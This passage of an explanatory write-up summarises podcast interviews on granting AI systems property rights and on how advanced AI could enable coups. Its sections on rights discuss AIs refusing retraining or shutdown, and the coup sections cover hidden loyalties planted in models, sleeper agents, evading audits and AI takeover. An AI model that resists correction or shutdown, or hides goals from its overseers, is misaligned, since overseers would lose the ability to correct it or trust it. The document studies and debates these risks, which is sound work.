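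Salib said that Filan should be "medium worried". He conceded that the model does lead to war now if there is a predictable date in the near future when trade will stop being worthwhile. But countries and companies mostly behave as if they could go on trading indefinitely. The United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources, yet it buys Guatemalan coffee. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Guatemala isn't rapidly becoming more powerful than the United States.

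For the longer run, Salib suggested that humans and AIs could bargain over AI progress, though he had not worked out the details. An AI might agree not to improve itself rapidly if humans promised not to keep building stronger competitors.

### What would humans have to sell?

Trade keeps the peace only while each side has something the other wants. AI systems may eventually do every job better than people, but Salib argued that people could still be worth hiring. For example, suppose Alice, an excellent tax lawyer, bills $2,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, a tax preparer, would need an hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $1,000 in lost billing, so she gains $700 by hiring Betty, even though Betty is slower. Betty has what economists call a comparative advantage, because she gives up less than Alice does by spending time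 on the task.

Salib and Goldstein apply the idea to an imaginary AI whose main goal is to find prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, so the AI never runs out of valuable work. If it used its chips to steer a maintenance robot around its servers, it would find fewer primes, so it might pay a person to do the maintenance.

This depends on what the AI is short of. An AI short of computer chips could gain by hiring people, who don't need chips to live. But people do need energy, and an AI short of energy would do the work itself because it would use less energy than a person. It would also have a strong reason to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

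Filan pointed out that even where comparative advantage exists, human wages could be too low to live on. Explaining a task to a human might also take the AI more effort than the task is worth. Even sweeping around the servers could be complicated to explain if some parts can be swept with only one kind of broom and others can't be touched at all. Salib agreed that both could happen and wanted economists to study when they would.

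Salib also said it matters a lot that useful trade has no obvious end. Filan asked whether people should therefore avoid studying whether trade would end, or at least avoid telling the AIs what they found. Salib thought more knowledge would probably help people shape the future. But if the research showed that trade would soon end, publishing it could cause the war it predicted.

### Owning, training and counting AI systems

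Salib called the paper "agenda-setting" and said that many practical questions still had no concrete answer, including Filan's question of how a company could profit from an AI it doesn't own. An AI with these rights could refuse work, and its maker couldn't simply switch it off. Filan compared the proposal to demands that companies publish the weights of every model, which sound good for AI progress but might remove the reason to train models at all. Salib accepted that granting rights and doing nothing else could stop companies from building such systems or drive them abroad. He suggested that an AI could instead owe its maker perhaps 15 or 20 percent of its revenue until the investors had earned a hundred times their money.

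An AI system with rights might be entitled to refuse further training. Developers improve a model through a long series of small changes to its weights, which can alter its goals, and the model might qualify for rights partway through. Salib had barely considered this problem. Filan suggested freeing one copy and continuing to train another, but Salib noted that the free copy would have reason to object to a stronger competitor so much like itself. A right to refuse training would limit how capable training could make AI systems, which Salib thought might be a good thing.

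It is also unclear what counts as one AI. It could be a set of weights, the weights plus the software around them, or a single conversation. Salib said lawyers should treat this as a practical question and choose the unit that makes contracts work at the lowest cost. The law once gave property rights to households, in effect to the father, and it now treats a corporation of thousands of people as a single party. Filan suggested that parts of an AI that can't communicate with each other shouldn't share a legal identity, since one part would be bound by contracts another had signed. Salib agreed, but said he was only brainstorming.

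Filan then asked what happens when a buyer can't check the goods. A misaligned AI might sell a vaccine that works at first and kills people five years later. Salib answered that contract law can work even if sellers don't care about their customers, as long as they expect to pay if they cheat. He added that the time limit for suing often starts when the buyer discovers the harm or reasonably could have. This works for an ordinary defect but not for a vaccine that kills most of humanity because, as with the peace treaty, nobody would be left to sue.

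### Making AI systems pay for harm

An AI that owns property has something to lose, so a court could fine it as it fines a company. Salib and Goldstein see rights as the basis for a larger body of law that would also impose duties on AI systems. They would withhold some rights, because an AI that could freely copy or improve itself might quickly become too strong for trade to restrain, and one with full privacy could hide its abilities.

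Salib told Filan that the plan would be compatible with some monitoring but not with total control, which counts as an attack in the model. Safety tests raise the same problem, because an AI that faces shutdown or retraining if it fails has the same reason to resist as an AI that is property. Salib would rather respond to a worrying result with extra reporting duties, though he wasn't sure what to do about a system that turned out to enjoy human suffering.

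Salib thought that the AI itself should bear much of the liability for any harm it causes, because its maker would no longer control it. In his view, the maker could still be liable for careless training. He was in the early stages of a paper on how to divide the liability.

A new AI might have little money, however, and could do far more damage than it could pay for. Filan adapted Weil's insurance scheme and proposed that the AI should have to buy liability insurance from its maker. The maker would then lose money if the AI caused harm, so it would have a reason to build a safe one. Salib objected that an AI would pay almost anything for a policy it needed to gain its freedom, and the maker, as the only permitted seller, could charge a monopoly price. Letting other insurers compete would lower the price but weaken the maker's incentive. Filan agreed that this was a pretty bad problem.

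Salib's alternative was to deny AI systems bankruptcy and make them pay their debts out of future earnings. That would work less well for a model that newer ones soon made obsolete.

### From law review to law

The paper appeared in the *Virginia Law Review*. Students choose and edit the articles at American law reviews. This astonished Filan, who is used to machine learning conferences, where senior researchers make the final decisions. Salib believed that all the editors of the *Harvard Law Review*, perhaps 60 people, vote on what to publish. He mildly favored student editing because expert reviewers can push authors toward narrow topics and block unfashionable ideas.

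Salib said that almost nobody reads legal articles, not even law professors, but that officials can take ideas from them when they want a new policy. His example was Lina Khan, who wrote an article on monopoly as a student and later led the Federal Trade Commission. He hoped his own proposal would be available in the same way if governments suddenly decided they had to act on advanced AI.

When Salib began the draft in the summer of 2024, he thought it might be too strange to publish. Until then, law professors had resisted the premise that AI systems might have goals and act on them, but at Fordham that fall, the faculty went straight to arguing about the payoffs. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, had already shared the paper on a forum and written that it matched many of his own thoughts about AI governance (Barnett, 2024). Forethought, where both authors are visiting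 scholars, interviewed them on its podcast. Salib found that the skeptics were mostly people who expect superintelligence soon and doubt that changes to the law would accomplish anything. Their view is partly consistent with the paper, which excludes systems that could reliably overpower humanity.

Some American legislatures have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho passed a statute denying AI systems legal personhood in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also bar AI systems from owning property. Salib's proposal doesn't require lawmakers to call an AI system a person, but an AI that couldn't own anything would have little reason to trade.

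### Property rights without human work

Guive Assadi argues that AI systems should have property rights even if no one wants to hire humans. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells AI developers simulated environments for training their models. Filan interviewed him in February 2026 for the AXRP episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. In the future Assadi describes, AI systems do essentially all the work, and humans live off their land and shares. The AIs leave human property alone because taking it would make their own less secure. He also argues that if AIs could demand wages, companies would have more commercial reason to align them.

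Assadi's example is Alaska, where property is worth about a trillion dollars in total. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to seize that property and divide it among themselves. Assadi argued that they hold back partly because everyone else would wonder who was next and would have less reason to work or invest. After the Bolsheviks confiscated most of Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent.

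Filan replied that Alaskans would put up some fight, and that other Americans are in much the same position as Alaskans. He took Assadi's case to be that property rights are valuable because people can't do useful work without them. If humans produced nothing, he said, AIs would gain little from protecting their property and could draw a clear line between owners who work and owners who don't. Assadi answered that AI systems will differ in ability and that newer ones will keep replacing older ones. An AI that is useful today may later be obsolete and living on its savings, as the humans would be, so it would not want a rule that owners who don't work lose their property.

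Filan thought AIs might escape this fate through upgrades, since engineers can inspect and change an AI far more easily than a brain. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies. Tasmania is a less comforting example than Alaska, which the two discussed later in the interview. British settlers took Tasmania from its Aboriginal people while keeping property rights secure among themselves.

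Assadi's argument doesn't require anyone to hire humans, so it avoids the objections about wages and about explaining tasks to them. But it relies on AIs expecting to become obsolete, and Salib's version of AI rights could weaken that expectation if it let AI systems refuse further training and so slow the arrival of better ones.

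## Could AI let a small group seize control of a country?

Salib and Assadi worry about AI systems that stop obeying people, while Tom Davidson worries about systems that obey only a few. Davidson is a senior research fellow at Forethought. He told Filan that Forethought hopes to succeed the Future of Humanity Institute as a home for research on the largest questions of strategy. According to his website, he previously worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the UK's AI Security Institute. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. Filan interviewed Davidson about the report in August 2025, in the AXRP episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

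### How coups work without AI

Filan began by asking how people stage coups, and Davidson described two kinds. In a military coup, officers seize power suddenly and illegally. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a head of state removes the checks on the office bit by bit, by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changing the laws. It is hard to say when such a coup has happened. Davidson's best example was Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-20th century that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

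Filan thought it sounded crazy that a minority of an army could seize a country, since a third of the troops ought to lose to the other two thirds. Davidson cited *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that plotters mainly need to make soldiers expect the coup to succeed. Soldiers don't want to fight their own countrymen and would rather be on the winning side. Before a coup, even those who hate the government obey it, because they expect everyone else to. The plotters might seize a radio station and announce that they have won, or gather the top commanders, declare that all of them support the coup, and see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, each commander concludes that the others support it. A tenth of an army could therefore win even if most of the rest preferred the old government, as long as they didn't know that about each other.

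After a coup, the new rulers still need people to cooperate. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be as well, so a president who wanted to break the law would get little help from them. Executive coups are also rare, but Davidson thought democracies looked less secure against them, and cited Hungary.

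### What AI would change

Even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers. Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI could eventually replace them all. Strikes would achieve little if AI did the work, and a new ruler could do without the supporters who had helped with the coup. Their report is about AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

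Filan asked how much of this AI could already do. Davidson recalled two studies that found AI close to the most persuasive humans. In one, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI systems post arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Davidson expected skill at political strategy to arrive later than skill at coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer during training.

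### Systems openly loyal to one leader

The simplest route is open to a head of state, and it takes neither brilliant strategy nor much violence. Suppose tensions with China rise and the United States rushes to automate its military. The president says that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief without checking whether each order is legal, as drones always have. Critics object that this would make a coup possible, but the president has enough supporters to push the policy through. The president can then ignore the courts and Congress more and more openly. If protesters gather, the president can order robots to clear the streets, which human soldiers might have refused to do. AI systems replace officials who resist.

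Davidson told Filan that it would be enough for 10 percent of the AI systems to be loyal if the other 90 percent were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

Filan pointed out that much of this might be legal. The president is the commander-in-chief, some lawyers hold that the president personally controls the whole executive branch, and the Supreme Court tends to follow the Constitution's text rather than its drafters' presumed intentions. Davidson thought the Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control over the military. But the drafters weren't thinking of robots, and he wasn't confident that the text forbids a robot army that obeys only the president.

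Davidson thought the president's opponents would struggle to counter with AI of their own. The government would control the robots, so nobody else could install software on them, and an outside AI could give advice but would have no legal authority to act. Filan imagined admirals winning over their own robot troops, but Davidson thought the people who buy and set up the software would have a better chance. If so, the plan is most vulnerable early on, while it still needs human officials to approve and install the systems.

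Filan also pointed out that this kind of coup seems to depend on successful alignment, which is awkward for his own field. Davidson replied that a president who knew an AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it an army, but that a misaligned AI may well appear aligned. The president would then stage the coup and later lose power to the AI. On this view, solving alignment makes a coup more likely only if people would otherwise have known the problem was unsolved.

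The head of an AI company could also use openly loyal systems to replace employees who might object or talk to the press. But no army would knowingly buy weapons that obey the supplier's chief executive, so a company that wanted to control the military would have to hide its systems' loyalty.

### Systems with hidden loyalties

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the law and its users while working for someone else. Government officials or foreign spies might try to create one, but Davidson and his co-authors think the leaders of AI projects are the greatest danger. A chief executive who had already replaced the staff with loyal AI could have it build the hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, and eventually some of these models would be running military systems. Researchers have already built "sleeper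 agents", experimental models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it.

Davidson saw more obstacles for a company than for a president, who can act openly. A company couldn't be sure what tests outsiders would run, and even five years later someone might apply a better test to an old copy of the weights and expose the plot. Davidson thought it would be very hard to get away with this using the unreliable models of 2025. A general-purpose model also wouldn't control the weapons directly. It would have to influence the design of hundreds of specialized systems while contractors and the military, who already worry about Chinese spies, checked the work.

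Filan hoped for a further obstacle, which he called his "hopium". A company that can give an AI secret goals should worry that the AI already has secret goals of its own. Anyone who used that AI to seize a country might be handing the country to the AI.

Davidson wasn't convinced, because an AI that can deceive people won't necessarily deceive its maker, and the company might have much better tests than any outside auditor. He also expected hidden loyalties to become possible before AI systems could scheme on their own, because a company could put a huge research effort into helping a model pass every test, while a model acting alone would have to work out how to pass them.

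Filan replied that even 95 percent confidence might not be enough, because people who run AI companies seem to live comfortably and a 1 in 20 chance of hastening an AI takeover ought to deter them. Davidson answered that a company that releases a model has already accepted some risk that the model is misaligned, and adding a loyalty needn't make that risk much larger. Filan then pointed out that the plotters would also have to spread their AI further and faster, especially in the military. Davidson hadn't thought of this and said it provided some hope. But he expected companies to deploy their models everywhere anyway, and Filan accepted that a little extra deployment probably wouldn't make the difference. Filan's objection therefore applies mainly to companies that already take misalignment seriously.

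Filan also wondered whether someone below the chief executive, such as a head of alignment, could seize control. Davidson thought the people who shape a model's goals were better placed, particularly if they colluded with the people who test it. This is one reason he wants companies to keep the two teams' work separate.

### Exclusive access to the best systems

A small group could also gain an advantage by having much better AI than anyone else. Only a few organizations can afford to build the leading models, and one whose AI could improve itself might pull far ahead of the others. Its leaders could then keep the best model for themselves, citing security. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on models that companies use internally, describes a similar scenario, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next system.

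A company has this kind of access by default, while a president would have to intervene heavily in AI development to get it. Davidson thought the most obvious use of this access was to get advice on installing loyal systems. He was unsure whether it could be enough by itself to seize control. The AI would have to invent superior weapons and produce them quickly in a few automated factories, and he said that expecting this requires believing "the more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligence.

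Filan compared AI companies to arms manufacturers, which make plenty of fighter planes but don't overthrow governments. Davidson agreed that he knew of no case in which one had. But arms manufacturers would need soldiers to use the weapons, and many separate suppliers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would make the soldiers unnecessary, and perhaps only one, two or three companies will have the most powerful AI. The closest precedents they discussed were the American fruit company that arranged a coup in a "banana republic" and Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose mercenaries marched toward Moscow and then gave up.

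### How likely, and how bad?

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, roughly the same as his figure for a takeover by misaligned AI, but called the number "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would use it to gain some extra influence. As an early example, he said Elon Musk had altered the chatbot Grok's instructions so that it would promote Musk's political views. He was less sure that a leader would attempt something egregious, or that it would work. If each of those has a 40 percent chance, the chance of both is 16 percent, and including the likelier steps lowers it a little further. Davidson then noticed that the chances of a coup through a company and through the government should perhaps be added together, which would raise the total.

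Davidson thought the risk was much larger in China and Russia, where the leaders already hold most of the power, and said it sometimes felt "a bit hopeless". Filan suggested that AI companies could refuse to sell to the countries most at risk. Davidson expected that this would only delay the problem, because China would eventually develop powerful AI and sell it to other autocracies.

Davidson ranked coups as the second most important danger of AI, after AI takeover, but he would put extra effort into coups first because so few people work on them. He also ranked coups above terrorism with AI-designed pathogens. He reasoned that hardly anyone wants to kill everybody, and all the powerful people want to stop those who do, while many people want more power and some of them will control the best AI.

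Filan asked whether a coup would also make a country more dangerous to its neighbors. Davidson thought it could. American companies now compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps prices down, and many Americans favor trade and democracy. A dictator could force the companies to charge foreigners extortionate prices and use the country's lead in AI to dominate the world.

In an earlier essay, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leaned toward thinking that AI takeover would be less bad. He argued that developers train AI systems to be honest and kind, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. Someone who seizes a country is also likely to be worse than the average person, and could be sadistic or vengeful.

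*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* includes some good reasons to doubt its own claim. If an AI took over, its training would have failed at least in part. Future models may also learn mostly from automated tasks that reward efficiency rather than kindness, and a human ruler who already had everything might have less reason to mistreat people. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, recalled that several people there had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

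### Safeguards and their costs

Davidson wants AI systems to obey the law rather than any one person, and to refuse to help with a coup. Filan worried that this could make countries too stable. The United States exists because some of Britain's colonies broke away illegally, and people in an authoritarian country might need to do the same. The law is also often unclear. Filan said he was only 90 percent sure that the US Air Force is constitutional, since the Constitution mentions only an army and a navy.

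Davidson had assumed that a sensible version of the rule would leave enough room to change the law, but agreed that in practice it might lock in too much. If California declared independence illegally, with most of the country in favor, an automated army would have to support one side or do nothing, and its designers would have made that choice in advance, perhaps without realizing it. One alternative was for the AI to predict how the Supreme Court would rule if the judges were acting in good faith. Without the good-faith condition, judges who joined a coup could bring the army with them. Another alternative was to tell AI systems to be wise in such crises and weigh everyone's interests, but that would give them a lot of discretion.

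Anthropic has since adopted a rule of this general kind for its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values the company tries to instill. Claude is supposed to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks, as *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the *California Law Review*'s website, points out. A critic writing for Lawfare asked where a company gets the authority to issue a "constitution". The rule covers the company's leaders, but they could rewrite it and train the next model differently.

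Audits are meant to catch hidden loyalties. Davidson especially wants research on whether testers can find a loyalty that someone has deliberately concealed, because most existing work is about misalignment that arises by accident. He also wants companies to guard against secret changes to a model's weights as well as theft. Companies could deposit a copy of each model's weights in a secure place, where auditors could examine it years later with better tools. Filan asked how anyone would know that the copy matched the model in use and suggested that computer chips could check, an idea Davidson liked. But such a store would be an attractive target for thieves, and an audit is of limited use if the company's AI is far more capable than the auditors'.

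Wider access would keep any one group from having the best AI to itself. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing advanced capabilities with several parts of society and being open about what the systems can do. Sharing conflicts to some extent with Seger's case for restricting dangerous models, because every additional group with access could misuse them or let them leak. Davidson's proposal would allow the weights to stay private, but he told Filan that nobody had worked out which bodies should get access.

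Filan suggested that employees who move between companies already help by spreading technical knowledge and making plots harder to hide. Davidson thought even two separate companies would provide many of the benefits. Each company's AI could check the other's for hidden loyalties, and one could control a military robot while the other could shut it down.

For the same reason, Davidson preferred several regulated companies to one national AI project. He thought a carefully designed national project could still be safer than the current situation, in which little constrains either the companies or a president who wants to use their models.

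Filan also asked what individuals could do, including sabotage. Davidson encouraged employees to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle. But he opposed secretly altering a model to prevent a coup, because that is so similar to giving it a secret loyalty.

### Objections to the report

When Davidson posted a summary of the report on LessWrong, one commenter suggested that politicians who feared a coup might respond by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies, or by racing China even faster. Another replied that this would be a poor strategy, since only one small group can win and allies may turn on each other. That makes cooperation sensible, but the first commenter noted that leaders don't always see it that way. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. They hope that putting strong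 safeguards in place early would stop the opportunity from arising.

Davidson had written that coups would deserve attention even if they were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on them. A commenter objected that a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race to build more powerful systems. If a human takeover destroys 10 percent of the future's value and an AI takeover destroys all of it, the human takeover has the smaller expected loss whenever the chance of AI takeover is above 10 percent. Davidson puts that chance at about 10 percent, so on his figures the two expected losses are roughly equal.

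But the calculation assumes that human takeover would prevent AI takeover. Someone who replied to the comment doubted this, because people who stage a coup with AI must give it enormous power, and can't easily have humans supervise it when most humans oppose the plan. If the AI hands control back to the people behind the coup, alignment was probably going well and AI takeover was unlikely anyway, so coups would mostly replace futures in which nobody takes over.

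Davidson has continued to work on safeguards, and he discussed them in more detail in *How can we prevent AI-enabled coups*, an episode of the podcast of his organization, Forethought. He told Filan that "coup" can sound extreme and accusatory, and that it is often better to talk about the rule of law or "system integrity", which means that a system works as described and nobody has tampered with it.

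### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Davidson told Filan that AI companies might be in a weak position if a president demanded models without guardrails. Six months later, Anthropic and the Pentagon argued publicly about limits on military AI, though over surveillance and weapons rather than a coup. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Entered Its Manhattan Project Era*. The contract prohibited using Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without human oversight. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

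The Pentagon pressed four leading companies to accept such terms, but Anthropic had not agreed, Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Hegseth then threatened either to compel Anthropic to train a Claude that the military could use for any lawful purpose or to declare the company a supply chain risk. That designation would force other government contractors to stop using Anthropic's models in their work, according to The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow*. In late February, President Trump announced that the Pentagon would no longer work with Anthropic, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026). The Pentagon also declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

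The Pentagon argued that future combat is unpredictable and that private companies shouldn't dictate how the military uses AI, according to the Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026). Wildeford explains in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because current AI makes too many mistakes and doesn't reliably carry out a commander's intent. He adds that the Pentagon had originally accepted both limits and that neither side publicly explained why the Pentagon changed its mind.

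"Any lawful use" protects people only if the law is adequate and the government obeys it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* doubts that this administration would obey the law. Davidson's worry about robot armies applies even to a government that does, since an army loyal only to the president might be legal. Requiring human oversight of weapons would at least leave someone able to refuse an order. But in this case a company had set that requirement, and Davidson doesn't want company leaders to have unchecked power over military AI either. Lawfare argued, as Semafor noted in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, that the deeper problem was that the two sides were negotiating such terms at all. Davidson suggested to Filan building a consensus, especially among the institutions that check a president's power, that military AI should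 follow the law and answer to many people rather than one.
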